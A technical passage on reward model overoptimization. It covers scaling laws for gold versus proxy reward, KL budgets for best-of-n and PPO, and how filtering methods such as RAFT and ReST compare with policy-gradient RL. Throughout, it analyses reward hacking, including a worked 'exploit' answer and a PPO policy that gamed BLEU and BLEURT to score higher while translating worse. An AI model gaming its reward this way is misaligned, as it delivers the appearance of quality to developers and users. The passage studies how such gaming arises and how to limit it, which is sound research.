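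With a learned reward model, average proxy reward can't reliably guide an adaptive cutoff. The average also rises during overoptimization, so a rule that raises the cutoff whenever the average rises would tighten the filter just when tightening does harm. Tying the cutoff to the share of samples kept or to the measured KL divergence would control optimization pressure more directly, but wouldn't track gold reward either.

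## Estimating how much selection a reward model can bear

In the worked examples so far, gold reward starts to fall at a proxy score of 2 standard deviations, a figure chosen for illustration. With a real reward model, nobody knows the turning point in advance. Finding it requires gold scores for answers at many levels of selection, and human ratings are usually too expensive for that. Most researchers studying this therefore use a large reward model as the gold standard and train smaller ones to imitate it.

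### An experiment with a known gold reward

Gao and colleagues established this method at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded both rewards throughout.

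With both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Optimization improves results faster when $a$ is larger. A larger $b$, which mostly reflects the extremal Goodhart effect described earlier, means that results start to get worse sooner.

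Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. Only then did they run best-of-n up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the results matched the law's prediction. The RL law has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for very small changes. They used it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

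These are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one policy's best-of-10 answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its best-of-100 answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and its best-of-30,000 answer was about a pothole and scored 0.55.

### Where the two curves peak

Gold reward peaks where the derivative of the law is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$. For RL, it is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Squaring this $d$ gives the KL divergence at the peak, and substituting $d$ into the law gives the gold reward there.

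| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at the peak | $a^2/4b^2$ | $e^{2a/b-2}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

(One plot caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The best-of-n law can also be written as

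$$R = \frac{a^2}{4b} - b\left(d - \frac{a}{2b}\right)^2,$$

so the loss from missing the peak grows with the square of the miss. A developer who stops slightly early or slightly late loses very little.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models tolerate more selection. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $b$ fell smoothly for both methods, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For RL, the same value of $a$ fit all sizes, so the improvement came entirely from the smaller $b$, which makes the peak later and higher.

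More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced the loss. If that holds, measuring the loss is an easy way to get a first indication of how much selection a reward model can take.

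Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Only two policy sizes were compared, so this is weak evidence that the budget depends more on the reward model than on the policy.

The coefficients don't transfer to other projects. The gold reward model, unlike people, gave perfectly consistent labels, and it may share some errors with proxies of the same architecture. The curves also leave out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

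### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

PPO took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to decline from it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO moves the policy a little from its previous position at each step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

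With the same coefficients in both laws, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats and the RL curve at 403. A developer therefore can't use a limit measured with best-of-n as the limit for PPO.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain for the same gold gain, but its gold reward peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

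Wahi (2026) makes this point theoretically in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. One method can move the policy far in directions where the reward model stays accurate, while another makes a small change that concentrates probability on a flaw near the starting policy. Distance from the starting policy can limit the damage, but it doesn't determine which method does more damage.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

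Direct alignment methods such as DPO can also overoptimize, even though they don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts, with policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward. The win rate usually rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

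The RL law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve without showing which formula is right. Policy size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter policy began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest one showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This needn't contradict the earlier finding about policy size, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model.

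### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has fitted the best-of-n law to a reward model and found $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, with gold reward in standard deviations. The peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1. Solving

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} = 4$$

gives $n \approx 147$. The developer plans to run RAFT with the best of 8 answers per prompt. As before, $t$ ideal rounds equal best-of-$8^t$.

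| Rounds | Equivalent best-of-n | KL divergence (nats) | Predicted gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 512 | 5.24 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 7.32 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 9.40 | 0.72 |

The run passes the peak in the third round. That round loses almost no gold reward but brings no benefit, and later rounds do real harm. By the ninth, the policy would be worse than at the start. Adding 1.20 nats per round would give only 3.61 nats after three rounds and wrongly place the run below the peak, because best-of-n divergences, unlike those of a hard cutoff, don't add up across ideal rounds.

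A developer who uses a hard cutoff needs to convert the budget into a fraction of answers to keep. Proxy reward is a better basis for this conversion than KL divergence, and a cutoff yields less of it than best-of-n at the same divergence. With normal scores, best-of-147 raises the proxy by about 2.64 standard deviations. A cutoff that does the same keeps about 1.1% of answers, at 4.5 nats, whereas matching the divergence would mean keeping $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Two ideal rounds at the top 10% keep 1%, which is already slightly more selection than the 1.1% cutoff.

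The budget is sensitive to the fit. If the true $b$ were 0.35, the peak would be at about 2 nats, or best-of-20, and the second round would go past it. This modest error in $b$ changes the best $n$ by a factor of seven because $n$ grows exponentially with the divergence.

Applying the law to repeated fine-tuning is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues fitted it to selection among samples from a fixed policy, with no fine-tuning on the selected samples. Real RAFT runs reach much less selection than the ideal, so the peak would probably come later than the third round. They also change the policy in ways that selection doesn't, which the law can't account for. The table is best used to decide when to start collecting gold ratings, which in this example is after the first round.

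### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let $C$ be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, $B$ the KL budget in nats, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of gold reward. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, where gold rewards are independent and normal, no policy can gain more than

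$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{B,\ \log(1+2\rho C)\}}.$$

So the achievable gain grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. Moving $B$ nats from a policy that ignores reward is roughly like choosing the best of $e^B$ random answers. The best of $k$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above the mean, which gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2B}$. The second bound comes from the data. $C$ comparisons involve at most $2C$ answers, and the dataset holds no information about any others, so picking an answer outside it gains nothing on average. Even someone who knew the exact gold reward of every compared answer could only choose the best of the roughly $2\rho C$ relevant ones.

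Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly reachable by comparing every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2C}$ answers, which ranks the set completely. They then pick the best answer from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. Since the logarithm of $\sqrt{2C}$ is half that of $2C$, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$ when both the budget and the number of relevant comparisons are large.

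They tested the data side of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of $n$, and recorded the highest gold gain for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log C}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt C$ and 57.1% for a line in $C$.

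The square root is less certain than the logarithm. For the same proxy, a line in $\log C$ explained 99.0% of the variation, not significantly different from the square root, and it fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. With exact labels, the square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fits explained around 95% or 96% of the variation. The law also held fairly well when the gold rewards weren't quite normal and when the researchers reweighted the samples to imitate KL-penalized RL instead of using best-of-n.

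Either way, adding comparisons improves robustness slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log C}$ by 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%.

One proposal is to set the KL budget in proportion to $\log(\rho C)$, but the logarithm itself isn't a safe budget. Nobody knows $\rho$ for a real set of prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 13.3 nats if every answer is relevant and 6.4 if one in a thousand is. The proof also assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected gold reward. Ordinary reward models don't have this guarantee. Gao's team trained theirs on 90,000 comparisons (logarithm 11.4) and saw gold reward fall in best-of-n experiments that reached only about 10 nats.

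The experiment tested selection among samples, with no policy training and no human preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave both to future work. For someone planning a filtering run, the law is better evidence about whether to collect more comparisons than about how many rounds to run.

### Why best-of-n declines at large n

The fitted laws describe a peak without explaining it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive one from two competing risks. If $n$ is small, the samples may not include a good answer. If $n$ is large, they are more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model badly overrates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the starting policy's answers. Once $n$ is large enough, best-of-n falls short of a given better policy by at most a constant times

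$$\frac{R_{\max}\,c\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The number $c$, called coverage, measures how much more probable the better policy's answers are under that policy than under the starting one.

The factor of $\sqrt n$ arises because best-of-n makes an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, so it raises the mean squared error by at most a factor of $n$, and the root-mean-square error by at most $\sqrt n$. Similarly, a hard cutoff that keeps a fraction $q$ of answers makes each kept answer $1/q$ times as likely. The root-mean-square error among the kept answers can therefore rise from $\varepsilon$ to as much as $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, which is ten times the original when 1% are kept.

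That is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n really does suffer it on some problems. Balancing the two terms puts the best $n$ at roughly

$$\left(\frac{R_{\max}\,c\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}.$$

If we ignore the logarithm, halving the reward model's error raises the best $n$ by a factor of only 1.6. The formula shows how the best $n$ changes, but a developer can't easily use it to calculate that value, because $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are usually unknown and differ between prompts.

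Their experiments show how much the outcome depends on the reward model. They drew 8,192 answers per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and used four open reward models to select among them. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with unselected answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
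| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

On GSM8K, using the weakest reward model to choose among thousands of answers gave worse results than not selecting at all. Performance also dropped on MMLU, but by about the margin of error. The other three reward models still helped at the same $n$. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three tests.

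In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured a steep fall in accuracy when they used an OASST reward model to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$, the equivalent of three ideal rounds of best-of-8. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They attribute the decline in accuracy to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from the reward raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% at $n = 512$. Choosing the least unusual answer, without using the reward, gave 80.3% at $n = 512$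 and also beat the plain reward model on BigBench-Hard, scoring 22.1%. This fits their explanation, but it also suggests that this reward model was of little use on these tasks to begin with.

### Choosing n from gold scores

A developer who can afford some gold scores doesn't need a scaling law to choose $n$. As before, let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer, and let $g(u)$ be the average gold reward at that rank. The winner of $n$ samples has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, differentiate the winner's mean gold reward with respect to $n$ and set the result to zero:

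$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The left side is the covariance between $g(u)$ and $\log u$ among the current winners. Raising $n$ helps as long as higher-ranked winners are also better, and hurts once they are worse. In the earlier example, where gold reward falls above 2 standard deviations, the best $n$ is about 25, which gives a gold gain of 0.88, compared with 0.67 at $n = 100$.

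A hump is one of four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues describe for the curve of gold reward against selection. The shape depends on whether gold reward rises or falls with proxy reward at each end of the proxy ranking. If it rises at both ends, more selection keeps helping. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, more selection first raises gold reward and then lowers it, which produces the hump. The reverse pattern makes gold reward fall and then rise as selection increases. If gold reward falls with proxy reward at both ends, any selection hurts, and the starting policy is best.

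A bounded gold reward can give more than one turning point, although they state that it gives at most one. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all others are worthless. The chance that the winner is good is 61% at $n = 3$, 5% at $n = 45$ and 63% at $n = 1{,}000$. A developer can safely assume a single turning point only when gold reward rises and then falls along the ranking. A developer who sees a drop between two values of $n$ should therefore check a few larger ones before concluding that the peak has passed.

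Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates $g(u)$ from a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores and solves the equation numerically. A more direct way is to compute the whole curve from one pool of $N$ answers to a prompt. With the pool sorted from lowest to highest proxy score, the answer at position $i$ wins a random draw of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the expected gold score for every $n$ up to $N$. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives the relevant curve for a training run. Gao's and Aouad's teams both used this kind of estimator.

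Most of the ratings should go to high-scoring answers. At $n = 147$, half of all best-of-n winners come from the top 0.5% of the ranking, and a random sample of 1,000 rated answers would include only about five answers from that range. In one test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy matched gold reward exactly except in the top 5% of scores, where gold reward fell as the proxy score rose. From about $n = 50$, a tuned softer selection rule produced 10% more gold reward than best-of-n.

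The curve applies only to the policy that wrote the answers, so the best $n$ may be much smaller after a round of fine-tuning, possibly 1.

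## Filtering compared with policy-gradient reinforcement learning

A developer can use a reward model's scores to filter answers for fine-tuning or to train with policy-gradient RL. The two methods differ in how a few inaccurate scores affect training, how they treat bad answers, and how old their training samples are. Most experiments that compare them directly have measured proxy reward, and some of the results seem to conflict.

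### The same update with different weights

Both methods sample answers and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make some of them more probable. For an answer $y$, the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that raises its log-probability fastest. What differs is the number that multiplies this vector. A basic policy gradient multiplies it by the answer's reward minus a baseline $b$:

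$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The baseline is often the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. PPO instead uses a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward.

Gulcehre and colleagues derive the corresponding expression for ReST. If $\theta'$ stands for the parameters of the policy that wrote the batch, an Improve step moves $\theta$ in the direction

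$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\left[F(x,y;\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[F(x,y;\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The second term covers the human translations. The first resembles a policy gradient at the start of an Improve step, while $\theta$ is still close to $\theta'$, but with the filter $F$ in place of the value function, which estimates how much reward an answer will earn. So a policy gradient gives each answer a weight that depends on the size of its reward and can be negative. The filter's weight is always 0 or 1.

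### Four answers, one of them an exploit

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 3.0. The first three scores are accurate. The fourth answer exploits a flaw in the reward model and is worthless, so its gold reward is 0. The mean proxy reward, 1.125, serves as the baseline.

| Proxy reward | Gold reward | Policy-gradient weight | Weight, cutoff 0.7 | Weight, cutoff 0.9 |
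|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.925 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.325 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0 | +1.875 | 1 | 1 |

The exploit raises the baseline above the reward of every honest answer, so the policy gradient makes even the best honest answer less likely. Filtering with a cutoff of 0.7 gives that answer the same weight as the exploit. If the reward model scored the exploit at 30 instead of 3, the filter's weights would stay the same, but the policy gradient's weight on the exploit would rise to about 22.

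This protection disappears when the cutoff passes 0.8. At 0.9, the exploit is the only answer left to train on. Filtering limits an outlier's influence only while some honest answers still pass, and a rising cutoff removes those before it removes the exploit. RAFT has the same weakness from the first round because it keeps the highest-reward of $K$ answers. With $K = 4$, it would choose the exploit here.

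Even then, a filter limits how much one prompt can affect the rest of the batch. Suppose another prompt has four honest answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The policy gradient gives the best of them a weight of 0.3, less than a sixth of the exploit's 1.875. RAFT would give the top answer to each prompt a weight of 1.

Policy-gradient methods can reduce the problem in several ways, with different side effects:

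- Clipping rewards at 1 changes the four weights to −0.425, −0.125, +0.175 and +0.375, so the good answer gains probability again. But the developer has to know where honest scores end, which is also what makes a cutoff hard to choose.
- GRPO divides the differences from the mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives −0.84, −0.57, −0.29 and +1.70. If the exploit scored 30, its weight would be only 1.73, but the good answer's would be −0.55, almost as low as the worst answer's −0.60.
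- A critic that still predicts a reward of 0.5 gives the good answer a weight of +0.3. As the exploit spreads, the critic learns to expect higher rewards, and the good answer's weight turns negative.

Reward models may also exaggerate large differences in score. Dong and colleagues checked their reward model against human choices and found it overconfident when it predicted a clear winner. They expected the overconfidence to matter less for RAFT, which uses only the ranking, but they didn't test that.

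### Where each method is heading

The weights describe a single update. Comparing the two methods' target policies shows the effect of long training. With a cutoff, the target is the starting policy restricted to the answers that pass. For RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the target is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{R/\beta}$. The table assumes that the starting policy gives each of the four answers a probability of 25%.

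| Target policy | Probability of the exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 25% | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Cutoff of 0.7 | 50% | 1.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Cutoff of 0.9 | 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 1.39 |
| RL, $\beta = 2$ | 54% | 1.85 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| RL, $\beta = 1$ | 80% | 2.51 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Filtering with a cutoff of 0.7 and RL with $\beta = 1$ move the policy almost equally far in KL divergence, but RL puts 80% of the probability on the exploit. RL gains more proxy reward per unit of KL, so in this example it reaches the flaw at a smaller KL divergence. The filter also does better at nearly equal proxy reward, with a mean gold reward of 0.40 against 0.25 for RL with $\beta = 2$. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 reverses the ranking.

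Exploits usually start out rare. Suppose the starting policy writes this one 0.1% of the time and splits the rest equally among the honest answers. A cutoff of 0.7 keeps a third of all answers, so it can at most triple the exploit's probability, to 0.3%. The optimal policy for RL with $\beta = 0.5$ writes the exploit 12% of the time, although its KL divergence from the starting policy is only half as large (0.54 nats against 1.10). Policy-gradient training still has to sample the exploit before it can reinforce it, so a short run may never reach that policy.

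Repeated filtering can also make the exploit common. Five ideal rounds of best-of-4 would raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 23% and then 64%. Because each round can raise an answer's probability only by a limited factor, the developer has a few rounds to notice the problem.

These calculations involve a single extreme score, so they don't show that filtering is safer in general. If the reward model instead slightly overrates many mediocre answers, large numbers of them can pass a cutoff, while a policy gradient gives them only small weights.

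### Whether bad answers need a push

On fresh samples, fine-tuning on the kept answers lowers the probability of the discarded ones as much, on average, as explicitly penalizing them would. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own answers is zero, so subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the expected update. With a cutoff of 0.7, half of the answers pass, and subtracting 0.5 turns the weights 0, 0, 1 and 1 into −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5. At first, filtering therefore acts like a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

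The equivalence breaks down as the policy moves away from the one that generated the batch. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of kept answers ends when the policy reproduces that set, but training can keep lowering the probability of a fixed set of bad answers indefinitely, because log-probabilities have no lower bound. Sampling new answers from the current policy prevents this, because bad answers appear less often in the training data as their probability falls.

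*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, can collapse without fresh samples. Trained on a fixed set of reasoning examples without a KL penalty, the model did well at first, but by the end of training most of its output was degenerate. Bad answers were still useful when the training method handled them carefully, and removing them from the dataset made results worse.

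The push's effect on the final policy is less clear. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the updates that raise probabilities from those that lower them. The updates that lower probabilities eventually helped shape the final policy in DPO, but they had no stable effect of this kind over a whole PPO run.

The two methods also measure distance from the target differently. An Improve step minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\tau\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, where $\pi^\tau$ is the filtered distribution. This divergence becomes large if the policy gives very low probability to any of the kept answers. KL-penalized RL minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is its target. This divergence becomes large if the policy produces answers that are rare under the target, but it increases little if the policy misses some good answers.

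*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) calls the filter's objective mode-covering and RL's mode-seeking. It argues that a mode-seeking method concentrates faster on a subset of high-reward answers. This is an advantage if the rewards are right, but if the highest-scoring answers are exploits, the method would presumably concentrate on those faster too.

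### Old samples and fresh ones

ReST samples rarely, because several long Improve steps reuse each batch. Policy-gradient methods usually sample again after one or a few updates.

| Method | Samples from the current policy | Reuses samples | Pushes bad answers down |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| ReST and repeated best-of-n | yes, in batches | yes | no |

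The table follows a classification by Tajwar and colleagues, who also tested how much fresh samples matter. They kept the size of each update constant and varied how many answers the policy generated at a time, so smaller batches meant fresher samples. In one task, the true reward favoured the shortest answers, which the starting policy rarely generated, and PPO had to learn this from a reward model. Sampling 64 or 128 answers at a time raised the proxy reward faster than sampling 192 or 256, and also led to a higher true reward. When the true reward favoured answers of average length, which the starting policy already generated often, the batch size hardly mattered.

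They repeated the test on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a separate gold reward model. They trained one policy with REINFORCE and another with reward-weighted regression, which resembles filtering but weights answers by their exponentiated reward instead of discarding those below a cutoff. Both policies reached a higher gold reward when trained on fresher samples.

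Reusing the same samples had a different effect. In the short-answer task, PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-n fine-tuning improved when it took two updates per sample instead of one, but too much reuse hurt it. Tajwar's team attribute the difference to PPO's correction for old samples. PPO multiplies each token's weight by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

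where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $s_t$ is the text before token $t$. Once the ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update, often by more than 20%, clipping stops PPO from pushing the token any further. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such correction, so training on old answers keeps pulling the policy back towards the one that wrote them.

A filtered batch sets a target that stays fixed as further training on the batch brings the policy closer to it. Policy-gradient training that keeps sampling has no such stopping point unless a KL penalty provides one. Infrequent sampling therefore slows the gain in proxy reward, but it also reduces the risk of overoptimization by limiting how much selection a developer can apply by accident.

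The contrast is weaker in practice because many RL systems now train on somewhat old samples. In asynchronous RL, one copy of the model writes answers while another learns, so the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. *COPC* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to use the same ratios and clipping as in PPO. But when the samples in the reasoning experiments described above were very old, most of them soon fell outside PPO's clipping range and PPO made little progress. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports that with very old samples, a few answers with large ratios also dominate the average, which makes the update as noisy as one from a much smaller batch. Its proposed fix is to take smaller steps when this happens.

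### RAFT against PPO

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with PPO on helpful and harmless conversations. Both started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and used the same reward model, which matched about 75% of held-out human choices.

| Policy | Mean proxy reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.77 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
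| RAFT, $K = 8$ | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, $K = 32$ | 2.29 | 4.03 |

RAFT reached a higher proxy reward than PPO only with $K = 32$. With $K = 8$, its reward was about the same as that of the better PPO run, but its perplexity was lower. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here human-preferred answers, so lower is better. PPO may be the better choice for small changes to the policy, because RAFT offered the better balance of reward and perplexity only once the mean reward passed about 1.85.

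Seven human experts then compared answers to 100 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred RAFT with $K = 32$ on 66 prompts and PPO with a coefficient of 0.1 on 14, with 20 ties. Against the other PPO run, RAFT won 44 and lost 32. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. GPT-4's judgments favoured RAFT by a wider margin in this second comparison, 69 to 28.

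The setup favoured RAFT in some respects. RAFT drew 32 answers per prompt, while PPO drew one. Because PPO has to hold four models in memory at once, the researchers trained only small adapter matrices for it, whereas RAFT updated all of the policy's weights. They tried three KL coefficients and two learning rates for PPO but did not vary its sampling settings. For RAFT, they fixed the learning rate and varied $K$, the temperature and the KL coefficient. PPO's fastest configuration took about 8.7 hours to converge, compared with 7.05 hours for RAFT with $K = 32$.

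A smaller experiment in the RAFT paper's appendix tracked a gold reward, computed by the 3-billion-parameter reward model from the main experiment. RAFT with $K = 16$ and PPO were each trained against two weaker proxy reward models, one built on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and one on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion.

RAFT and PPO both overoptimized. Gold reward rose, then fell while proxy reward kept rising or levelled off. With the GPT-2 proxy, RAFT reached a much higher peak than PPO in both proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then fell sharply. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the later decline in gold reward was much smaller. For both methods, gold reward usually began to fall around when the rise in proxy reward slowed or stopped. Dong and colleagues take this as a reason to stop training early.

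In this experiment, filtering didn't prevent overoptimization, and a better reward model did more to reduce it. RAFT's higher peak is an advantage only if someone stops the run in time. The researchers plotted rewards against training progress rather than KL divergence or proxy gain, so the result doesn't show which method loses more gold reward at equal selection pressure. They also rescaled the rewards, so the absolute heights of the peaks aren't meaningful. The gold model is also a weak standard, since it disagrees with about a quarter of human choices.

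### ReST against PPO

Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO on German–English translation. They used an existing PPO setup and gave it about as much training data as ReST had with one Grow step.

| Policy | Distinct samples | Mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | 16 million | 70.9 |
| PPO | 24 million | 71.6 |
| ReST, one batch | 16 million | 77.8 |
| ReST, two batches | 32 million | 83.1 |

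PPO raised the reward by less than one point, while ReST raised it by nearly seven with fewer samples. PPO's BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, fell by nearly eight points, but ReST's didn't change. The researchers regard the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking.

The results are at least as consistent with poor PPO training as with reward hacking. A policy that hacks its reward should score highly on it, but this one changed the translations a lot and barely improved its reward. The researchers saw clearer reward hacking when they used PPO to train directly on BLEU or on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. The policy quickly learned to exploit weaknesses in the metrics and could produce worse translations with higher scores.

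The human raters compared ReST variants only with the supervised policy, so the PPO comparison has no gold reward. BLEU is a poor substitute because it penalizes good translations that use different words from the reference. ReST raised proxy reward much more than this version of PPO did, but the experiment provides little evidence about which method overoptimizes sooner.

### Why two papers disagree about noise

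Dong and colleagues found RAFT steadier than PPO when they added random noise to the rewards. *Back to Basics* seems to find the opposite, with RAFT more fragile than a policy gradient under both noise and KL penalties. But its policy gradient was RLOO, which samples $k$ answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each one's baseline:

$$\text{weight of answer } i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j.$$

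An offset shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out of RLOO's weights, just as it does out of RAFT's ranking. PPO uses only one answer per prompt, so it can't separate such an offset from the answer's quality. Dong and colleagues also ran this test without recentering the rewards around zero. They say recentering usually makes PPO more stable.

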